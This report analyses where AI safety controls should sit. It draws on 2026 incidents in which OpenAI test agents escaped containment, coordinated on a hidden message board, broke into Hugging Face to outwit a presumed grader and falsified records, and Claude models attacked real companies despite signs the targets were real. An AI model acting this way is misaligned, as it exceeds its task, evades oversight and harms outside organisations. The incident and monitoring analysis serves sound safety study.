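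Researchers could fairly test STPA on present-day systems by having two teams study the same prescribing assistant for equal time before its introduction, one using STPA and the other an ordinary expert workshop. Each team would submit a sealed list of hazards. After a year, independent reviewers would compare both lists with the hospital's recorded errors and near misses, and count how many each team had predicted. They would also have to count the listed hazards that never appeared, since a team could otherwise win by listing everything it could think of. To find out whether STPA reduces harm, researchers would need a larger trial in which some hospitals carried out the analysis and acted on it, others did not, and both groups counted the wrong doses that reached patients.

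## Which controls failed when AI agents reached real systems during tests?

Controls failed at nearly every level when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents recognised that they were going beyond their task and carried on. The test environment had a way out, and OpenAI's staff saw warnings for weeks without understanding them. Two detailed reports published on 26 August, one by OpenAI and one by outside researchers, suggest that better containment and supervision would have been the surest way to prevent the break-in, although the model had probably learned its bad habits partly through earlier leaks in containment.

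### Warnings from May to July

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), warning signs appeared two months before the break-in. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach, though OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through a shared service that supplied agents with software packages. Within days, other agents were using the service to leave one another notes, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the notes and the internet access at about that time.

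The next warnings came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises in which a model must turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI runs the exercises without some of its usual safeguards to find the limit of what a model can do, and relies on an isolated environment to contain the agents. On 26 June, agents doing these exercises took administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day and responders traced the activity to the test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

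On 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed the service and it stopped working. Responders then discovered the takeover, took the service offline and rebuilt it with tighter permissions. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realize that the agents had a message board or why their communication mattered. Within 47 hours of the rebuild, agents were back on the internet by a different route.

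Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says more mildly that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' account fits the record better, because two weeks passed between the 27 June alert and the first intrusion at Hugging Face, during which OpenAI found the takeover, repaired it and started again.

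### The break-in

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to be isolated from the rest. About 1,200 of them found a new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% joined.

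About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers can use.

Many of the exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given those exercises worked out how to produce the right answer without doing the hacking. But they believed that a grader would read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool it and hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face. OpenAI had not installed any such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the answer it already had.

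OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal. METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. The model judged that roughly 60 mainly wanted to understand the grader, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not have time to check this classification carefully. If it is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

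Between 11 and 13 July the agents used login details that users had accidentally exposed, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to gain administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. They copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, but the attack was already fading because a large share of the agents had stopped at once early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some unrelated process shut them down, in which case the damage was limited partly by luck.

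### Five days between two announcements

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

A monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving the package service only on 19 July, eight days after the first intrusion. A day later staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same event. OpenAI then disclosed it quickly, telling the public on 21 July.

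Responders also took about five and a half hours to begin shutting down the tests, from the alert at 12:03 on 19 July until 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own storage and took control of one of the machines that their test environment ran on. Carlucci and colleagues listed a late order to stop as one of the hazards for a typical AI developer, and this delay is a real example.

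METR later found that many agents had acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, so the first public accounts needed correcting. In late July, Fortune (2026) had suggested that the models may not have thought of their work as cheating, and had quoted a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that silently changing a claim is a failure of reporting but publishing a dated correction is not. That seems fair, but anyone who based new rules on the July account would have misunderstood how the agents behaved.

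### Which level each failure belongs to

| Level | What the reports establish | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| The model's conduct | Agents recognised that the attack was out of scope; METR found none that alerted a person | That rewards during training caused this conduct |
| The test environment | Supposedly isolated agents shared a service that also led to the internet; many exercises were impossible | That there would have been no attack without the impossible exercises |
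| Company monitoring | Staff let the test run on after the 27 June alert; OpenAI restarted testing on 7 July | That OpenAI's newer monitors would have prevented the break-in |
| Hugging Face's defences | Flaws let the agents in; Hugging Face detected them and shut them out | That tighter defences would have stopped the agents and not just delayed them |
| Public reporting | Hugging Face disclosed first; OpenAI named its models five days later | That a public warning about the June takeover would have put other companies on guard |

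METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried. One agent decided not to take part because the activity was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher through a hacked system because it would manipulate a real person. Judging by its name on the board, this agent had also found the first way into Hugging Face, so it apparently objected to only some of the activity.

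METR is less sure of the finer details. It had too much text to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to search and summarise the records. METR noticed that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents look better than they were. At least 7% of the records also contained entries that agents had falsified, although the ones METR found were small experiments. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report points out.

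In the test environment, agents used a single service to get supplies, communicate with each other and get out. The impossible exercises gave them a reason to use it. Of the 898 exercises, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some unsolved exercises may be very hard rather than impossible, so this doesn't prove that impossibility was the cause, but OpenAI and METR both treat impossibility as a major factor.

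Hugging Face had no part in the test, so it falls outside the usual chain of developer, deployer and public bodies, but its defences became the last barrier. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the intruder carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, which the company had to reconstruct afterwards. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the safeguards on commercial AI models hindered this work because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, on its own computers. The company found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted defenders, but other outside companies affected by a test could still face the same obstacle.

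### Anthropic's open door

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In six of them, a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into one of three real organisations. The earliest break-ins dated from April.

Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment, misunderstood each other and left the internet connection open, so the models could reach real systems without having to escape. Anthropic had told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access. The models' exercise was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

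| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company with the same name as the fictional target, in four runs, and reached several hundred rows of real data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public registry; it ran on 15 real systems within about an hour | Considered that the internet was real, then talked itself out of it |
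| An unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is a poor estimate of how often Claude would attack a real system. This rate depends on how many runs led a model to a real system, and most probably never did.

Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That judgment understates the models' share of the blame, because Anthropic later found that they had discounted strong evidence that the targets were real. The operational failure is still clear. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before testing, or monitoring the logs during the tests, would have helped expose the problem sooner.

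Detection was worse than in the OpenAI case. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic and Irregular did not notice them until the review. Public incident databases could not have helped either. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), has the same date as Anthropic's announcement.

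### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reportedly opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access became known in August, and the Australian government received a report of it in September.

| Case | Access to real systems | Discovery by the developer or others | Notice to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | 20 July |
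| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though one was still out of reach on 30 July |
| Medicare | June | August | September |

These dates do not show whether the agent was taking a test, in training or doing ordinary work, so the case should not be counted as another escape from a test. If the agent had permission to browse the internet, there may have been no barrier to contain it. The delay matters in any of these situations because a government that doesn't know about the access cannot close the gap, find out whose files the agent opened or tell those people.

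Anthropic's case shows that a company can notify organisations within three days of identifying an incident. In the Medicare case, only the months of discovery and notice are known, so the gap could be anything from a day to two months. A regulator would need the exact dates and the reason for any delay before deciding whether the report was late. Hugging Face had its own alarms, but when an agent reads data without changing it, the developer's logs may be the only clear record that anything happened.

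### Pauses, repairs and inquiries

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved. It then found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI's wider pause, which held back its largest planned training run, ended on 28 August. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it began its review.

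OpenAI's security plan would put two independent layers of network barriers around risky tests and block those tests from reaching the internet, even indirectly. When the report appeared, OpenAI had already extended its monitoring of written reasoning to the training and testing of its leading models. It was still developing a tool for halting tests across the company and rules on who may order a halt. By November it had a 35-second cut-off, which shows that at least part of the plan had been carried out.

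By late November, companies had changed their test environments and restarted work, but the European Commission was still gathering information about what went wrong. California's attorney general had also opened an investigation.

### Would a better-behaved model have been enough?

In its summary of the incident, OpenAI calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. That description fits because a model that stopped when it recognised a real target would not have broken into Hugging Face, however weak the barriers. Anthropic's research model did stop, but only after it had got in, and newer Claude models still took severely harmful actions in Anthropic's later simulation.

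This is hard to rely on when there are many agents. If each of 20,000 agents had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of breaking out, there would be an 86% chance that at least one did. Getting that below 5% would require reducing each agent's chance to about one in 390,000. The agents were also not independent, since any that found a way out could share it with the rest.

OpenAI reports that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software that customers get. A hundredfold reduction would leave about seven of the 700 attacking agents. Those seven might never have found one another, but a single agent discovered the first way into Hugging Face. The instructions and software achieved the reduction without retraining the model. OpenAI calls them "system-level guardrails", but they are developer-side measures.

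The case for better containment and supervision is stronger. Closing the internet connection would have prevented all three of Anthropic's incidents, regardless of the models' reasoning. At OpenAI, people had at least two chances to stop and investigate, on 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI tuned its searches with hindsight, and METR did not check the claim. An earlier alert would also have achieved little if the staff on call had again let the test continue. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts, which makes stopping the default, addresses this weakness more directly than another monitor would.

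Barriers alone would not have been enough. OpenAI repaired its package service in early July, and the agents found another flaw within two days. Weak barriers and the models' training are also overlapping explanations, because some of the agents' training took place while the package service was flawed. OpenAI found cases in which training had rewarded models for getting around their restrictions, and such behaviour became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. Flaws in the environment could therefore teach a model to get around restrictions, and rebuilding the environment did not remove that behaviour.

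So far, only OpenAI has given an account of how much those rewards contributed. METR has called for independent investigations that would trace misconduct to particular training runs and judge whether a company's planned remedies would work. The Decoder reports that such investigations could take weeks or months. Until one is done, OpenAI has to run its hacking tests on the assumption that the next model may also try to escape.

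## Can controls outside the model make up for failures inside it?

Controls outside the model can make up for many of its failures, as long as they don't fail for the same reasons. Suppose the hospital has three controls against tenfold overdoses: the model's training, a dose cap in the ordering software and a pharmacist's check. Each misses one overdose in ten. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same overdose is

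0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose a tenth of each control's misses have one shared cause, such as a wrong body weight in the child's record. That cause defeats all three controls in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. Each control misses another 9% for reasons of its own, so the chance that all three miss is about

0.01 + (0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09) ≈ 0.0107, or 1.07%

An overdose is now almost 11 times as likely to get through, although no single control has become worse. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. If each of *n* controls misses a share *p* of cases, and a fraction β of those misses is shared, the chance that all of them miss is roughly

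βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

| Arrangement (each control misses 10%) | Chance that every control misses |
|---|---|
| Three controls, no shared cause | 0.10% |
| Three controls, a tenth of misses shared | 1.07% |
| Four controls, a tenth of misses shared | 1.01% |
| Three controls, a twentieth of misses shared | 0.59% |
| Three controls, all misses shared | 10% |

Adding a fourth control hardly changes the result, but halving the shared fraction nearly halves the risk. The hospital would therefore gain more from having a second nurse weigh the child than from paying another person to read the same record.

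### Shared causes in AI

Developers increasingly rely on layers of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a safety-trained model combined with input filters, output filters and other monitors. One company can run all of these layers, and often it also writes and grades the tests for them. If nobody at the company thinks of a hazard, the training, filters and tests will probably all miss it. Anthropic's pre-release checks, for instance, had never included an exercise with no permitted solution.

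A company's incentives can also be a shared cause, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. A developer that finds its model giving a dangerous answer can correct the answer and avoid bad press. But if it tests the model by building the best possible hacking tool around it and the tool works, the developer may have no way to prevent such use and would have to admit this when it releases the model. This gives it a reason not to run such tests. Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to lead them, but add that outsiders can also share a bias. Until shortly before they wrote the essay, much of the evidence on biological risks from language models came from groups with the same few funders.

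A model and its control can also share a cause of failure when the control is another model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 exam questions, each with one right and three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. A supervising model that makes the same mistake marks the wrong answer as correct, so it would miss about 1.8 times as many of these errors as it would if the models chose wrong options at random.

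Some agreement is natural because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and students would probably agree more than a third of the time too. Taking an exam is also very different from supervising an agent at work. But the more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, and that should worry anyone who relies on such supervision. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and warns that models' mistakes are becoming more alike just as people find them harder to detect and leave more of the checking to AI.

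Buying the supervisor from another company may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two different kinds of AI grader made correlated errors, even when the researchers switched to each supplier's higher-tier model. The researchers could not tell whether the correlation came from habits the graders shared or from something else, such as disagreement among the human markers. A simple dose cap can do much less than a second language model, but it could be a better safeguard for the hospital's assistant because it can't misread a sentence.

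Training methods can also share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven methods of aligning a model with seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in ability or a model that pretends to be aligned. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model all fit easily into current practice, but the same five conditions could defeat all three. Six of the seven methods could fail if a model behaved well in training and then applied what it had learned in a dangerous way elsewhere.

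Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument, not on experiments that made the methods fail together. But it suggests that adding more training methods would improve safety less than multiplying their failure rates implies. They left monitoring and governance out of the comparison, and consider such measures promising because they work so differently from training methods.

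### The case for putting developers first

A few companies train the leading models, so one correction can reach thousands of users. If a developer teaches its model to ask for a patient's weight when it is missing, even a rural hospital with no data analyst can benefit. Getting the same result hospital by hospital would take thousands of separate projects.

A fault in a model can spread as widely as a correction. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a language model. Each firm picked its model at random from a set of 20, yet about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If every firm had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have missed out (0.75²⁰). Much of the difference may be fair, since any sensible ranking would reject applicants who suit the job badly. But an applicant whom the models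 misjudge in the same way can't avoid the error by applying to another firm. A developer's correction benefits every user, and it works best if some users also run their own checks.

The case for putting developer-side measures first is stronger when a company uses an unreleased model for its own research, because no separate deployer limits the model's permissions and no customer can notice a fault. The break-ins of 2026 showed that a model can do damage before its release. Outsiders may also struggle to judge the company's precautions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations. Even the people operating such a system may find it hard to understand and verify.

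That last point is also a reason not to leave the job to developers. If a company's staff can't fully check their own supervision, and the supervising model resembles the one it supervises, the company has a shared weakness that an outsider might catch. A legislature could require outside inspection of internal use, though the company's staff would still have to stop a dangerous run.

Some models may become too capable for outside controls to contain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to start improving itself in a repeating loop within two to ten years. Its paper *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that this would overturn present assumptions about what AI cannot do. A hospital's permissions or a bank's fraud checks would be little use against a system that understood them better than their designers did. On this view, society must not build such a model until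 it knows how to make it safe.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI could make matters much worse if AI turns out to develop like other technologies. They propose *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, as the main approach to catastrophic risk.

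The two sides disagree mainly about how fast AI will advance, which no existing test of a safety control can settle. But even if the AI Futures Project is right about the speed, work on the model may still fail. In Dung and Mai's comparison, an extreme or sudden rise in ability could defeat at least four of the seven alignment methods, including all three that are easy to adopt. A very fast advance would weaken controls at every level. The measure that would still help is the power to slow or stop development before the advance happens, which the developing company's management and governments hold.

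### The case for working outside the developer

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most safety questions have no answer until someone specifies where and how people will use the model. Their main example is a *phishing* email, which tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The email might say that a project has an urgent deadline and ask a colleague to look at an attachment. Nothing in that text is malicious, because the harm is in the attachment, which the model never sees. To refuse all such requests, a model would have to refuse to write ordinary office emails. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses are better placed to stop the attack because they check the link itself.

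The argument extends beyond misuse. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX 8 airliner. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough to show it was safe. The subsystem worked differently in the airliner in important ways, Boeing did not explain the differences to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. A hospital that accepts an AI model because it did well in another hospital relies on the same kind of evidence.

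Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some interventions belong in the model and others elsewhere, so ruling out either kind entirely is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this. Their essay is mostly about misuse, and they say that the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also accept that a model should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful in any context. The concession matters a great deal for the prescribing assistant, because a model that confuses milligrams with micrograms is dangerous in every hospital, and its developer can fix that.

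Some defences act on how a model is used rather than on the model itself, but the developer is still the one in a position to run them. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a company hosting its own model can review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveals far more about the user's intentions than a single request does.

Developer-side control stops working once anyone can download the model. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give this as a central reason for looking beyond developers. They also point out that a given level of ability gets cheaper to reproduce. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 did. A rule that applied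 to every model above a fixed level of ability would eventually have to cover small firms and perhaps private individuals.

The Singapore agenda estimates that downloadable models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading ones, depending on the ability. If that gap holds, a downloadable model could match Astra's abilities between December 2026 and September 2027. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws. That judgement looks out of date after Astra's results, so defences outside the developer are more urgent now than when they argued for them.

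Before release, developers of open models can still remove dangerous material from the training data, try to make a model "unlearn" an ability, or keep the model private. Bernardi and colleagues note that unlearning may be harder to undo than other safeguards, though it can also remove knowledge that students and scientists need. Safeguards on closed models also give people time to prepare before an open model catches up, but that time only helps if somebody uses it.

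### How a society adapts

Bernardi and colleagues call preparation *societal adaptation*, which means reducing the harm from AI abilities, assuming that those abilities exist and that people can get them. They divide it into three types by when someone intervenes. *Avoidance* makes a harmful use harder or riskier for the attacker, *defence* stops the use from succeeding, and *remedy* limits the damage if it succeeds anyway.

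Some defences against AI misuse don't depend on which model the attacker used or whether its developer trained it well. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write phishing emails to a company's staff. The company could avoid some attacks by making staff contact details harder to find. It could defend itself by training employees, installing warning tools, and limiting access to its most sensitive files to very few people, who would each need a colleague's approval to open them. To limit the damage from a theft, it could keep some false documents on its servers so that the thief can't tell which ones to trust. For attacks on power or water supplies, measures such as spare capacity and plans for rapid repair could limit the damage.

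Societies have adapted to dangerous technologies before. Pedestrian deaths in Britain rose and then fell, partly because of speed limits and road safety campaigns, but many people died before the numbers came down. Adaptation can also start too late for a harm that happens only once, such as the release of a new pathogen.

Relying on controls outside the model also places a burden on people, mostly those who did not create the risk. When any video could be fake, everyone has to spend more effort deciding what to believe, while the developer keeps the profits. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this and think developers should in principle bear some of the burden, but they see no legal tool for making developers do so.

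Governments have also been slow to fund resilience. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) attributes this to politics, because resilience requires governments to get better at ordinary policymaking, and a rule for AI companies is easier to justify than a programme for society at large. The essay still supports the effort because trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands relies on a single barrier, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. Those many defences would fail for different reasons, so they are less likely to all fail at once, but they offer no protection unless they are funded.

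### What 76 experts expected to work

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. Each expert also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. Eight measures did well on both questions.

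| Measure | Experts agreeing that it would reduce risk (lowest to highest of the four risks) |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Outside assessment of how a company tests its models | 63–83% |
| Outside audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Company governance focused on risk, such as a board risk committee | 59–79% |
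| Limits set by a third party that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

Almost two-thirds of the experts included outside audits among their ten measures. The experts had less confidence in measures that relied on a company's internal processes without independent oversight. This fits the worry about shared causes, because a company that assesses its own release has the same reasons to be optimistic at every step.

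The survey can't show whether developer-side or system-level measures deserve priority, because all 27 measures it covered were for providers of large models to carry out, even when a government or auditor would also take part. It left out things like a hospital's staff training or a bank's permissions.

The survey also measured expert opinion rather than actual effects. Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator oversaw them. Under those assumptions, the experts rated incident reporting very highly. California's reporting law, however, did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, at least in the state's view. This need not contradict the experts' rating, since they were judging a scheme that works and California's had a high threshold.

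The percentages don't show the size of an effect either. If 91% of experts agree that a measure would reduce a risk, they could all have a small reduction in mind. The 76 experts' opinions also aren't independent. Uuk and colleagues found some of the experts through recommendations and professional networks, so many will have read the same papers and may share the same mistakes. Only a quarter of the 303 people invited completed the survey, and people from industry made up 8% of those who did, compared with 17% of those invited. To test these opinions, researchers would need to compare the number and severity of incidents with and without each measure, and Uuk and colleagues call for data of that kind.

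### Do more controls make a system safer?

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that added safeguards can always make up for failures elsewhere in a system. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and where one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. An extra safety device adds more interactions. In a later example, Shell's protection system at Moerdijk closed the outlet and trapped the gas. An extra device may also hide a fault or encourage people to take more risks. Perrow concluded that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power, because no amount of added protection would make them safe enough.

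Nancy Leveson agrees with Perrow that accidents come from interactions as well as broken parts, but she rejects his conclusion that they are inevitable. She thinks he gave too much weight to one engineering method, adding backups in case a part fails. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design, or give people more time to respond. At Moerdijk, they could have asked beforehand when closing the outlet would be dangerous. For AI, Kroll and colleagues similarly prefer designs in which the hazardous state cannot arise to designs that need another control.

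They also object to multiplying failure rates. Organisations often assume that each part rarely fails, sometimes on the manufacturer's word, and then ignore the risk because the product is tiny. They also tend to leave out maintenance and the possibility of an accident in which every part works. The formula that includes a shared cause of failure is better, but it still treats each control's failure rate as fixed.

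People change their behaviour when they get a new safeguard. Suppose a doctor and a pharmacist each miss 10% of wrong doses independently, so that 1% get past both. The hospital adds an AI checker that also misses 10%, and expects the figure to fall to 0.1%. But the doctor and the pharmacist now trust the checker and look less carefully, so each misses 30%. The new figure is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.9%, almost the same as before the hospital added the checker. If each missed 35%, more wrong doses would get through than before. These rates are invented, but experiments on automation bias suggest that the effect is real.

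Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable is hard to test, because ten years without a disaster could be due to good design or luck. His warning about added controls is easier to apply. Before adding a control, the hospital can ask whether it removes a route to harm or only adds monitoring. Software that blocks any order without a measured weight removes a route, whereas another alarm on the doctor's screen only adds monitoring and competes with the existing alarms. Leveson's approach seems the better guide to design, as long as designers heed Perrow's warning and check what each new control might break.

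### Which level should act on which hazard

A hazard is usually best handled at the level where it can be detected in time and stopped. That level differs between hazards, and sometimes within a single hazard.

Information matters most for hazards such as biased decisions. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that chose which American patients should receive extra care. Its developers were worried about bias, but they used patients' past health costs as a measure of illness. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The model could still have scored extremely well on tests of how accurately it predicted costs. Finding the fault required comparing the model's scores with how ill the patients really were, and the hospitals and insurers using such a model have the records to do this.

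Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, has at least two forms. A model might escape or resist its developer, perhaps before release. Bernardi and colleagues also consider a gradual form, in which institutions hand over so many decisions to AI that they can't easily take them back. No developer can prevent this by changing a model, because each institution decides for itself what to hand over.

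The last column of the table names a backup that should fail for different reasons from the main control.

| Hazard | Level best placed to act | Reason | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a model that its developer hosts | Developer | It sees all of an account's requests and can close the account | Defences at the target, such as email scanners |
| Misuse of a downloadable model | Public bodies and likely targets | Nobody can supervise or recall every copy | The developer's choice of training data, and whether to release the model at all |
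| Operator error | Deployer | It sets the workload, the screen design and the approval procedure, and can see the results | Incident reports pooled across deployers, which can reveal a confusing product |
| Biased decisions | Deployer | It holds the records of who was affected and how | A regulator with power to inspect the software and records, since a deployer may prefer not to look |
| Agents exceeding their authority | Whoever runs the agent: the developer in testing, the deployer in ordinary use | That organisation grants the permissions and network access, and can withdraw them | Training the model to stop at a boundary; security at outside organisations |
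| Loss of control over a highly capable model | Developer's management | The danger may arise before release, and only the company can stop its own work within minutes | A public body with power to order a halt, advised by evaluators who don't depend on the company's own models |
| Gradual loss of control through reliance on AI | Deployers and public bodies | They decide which decisions to hand over and whether to keep staff who can take them back | Regular periods of work without the AI system, to show whether people can still manage |
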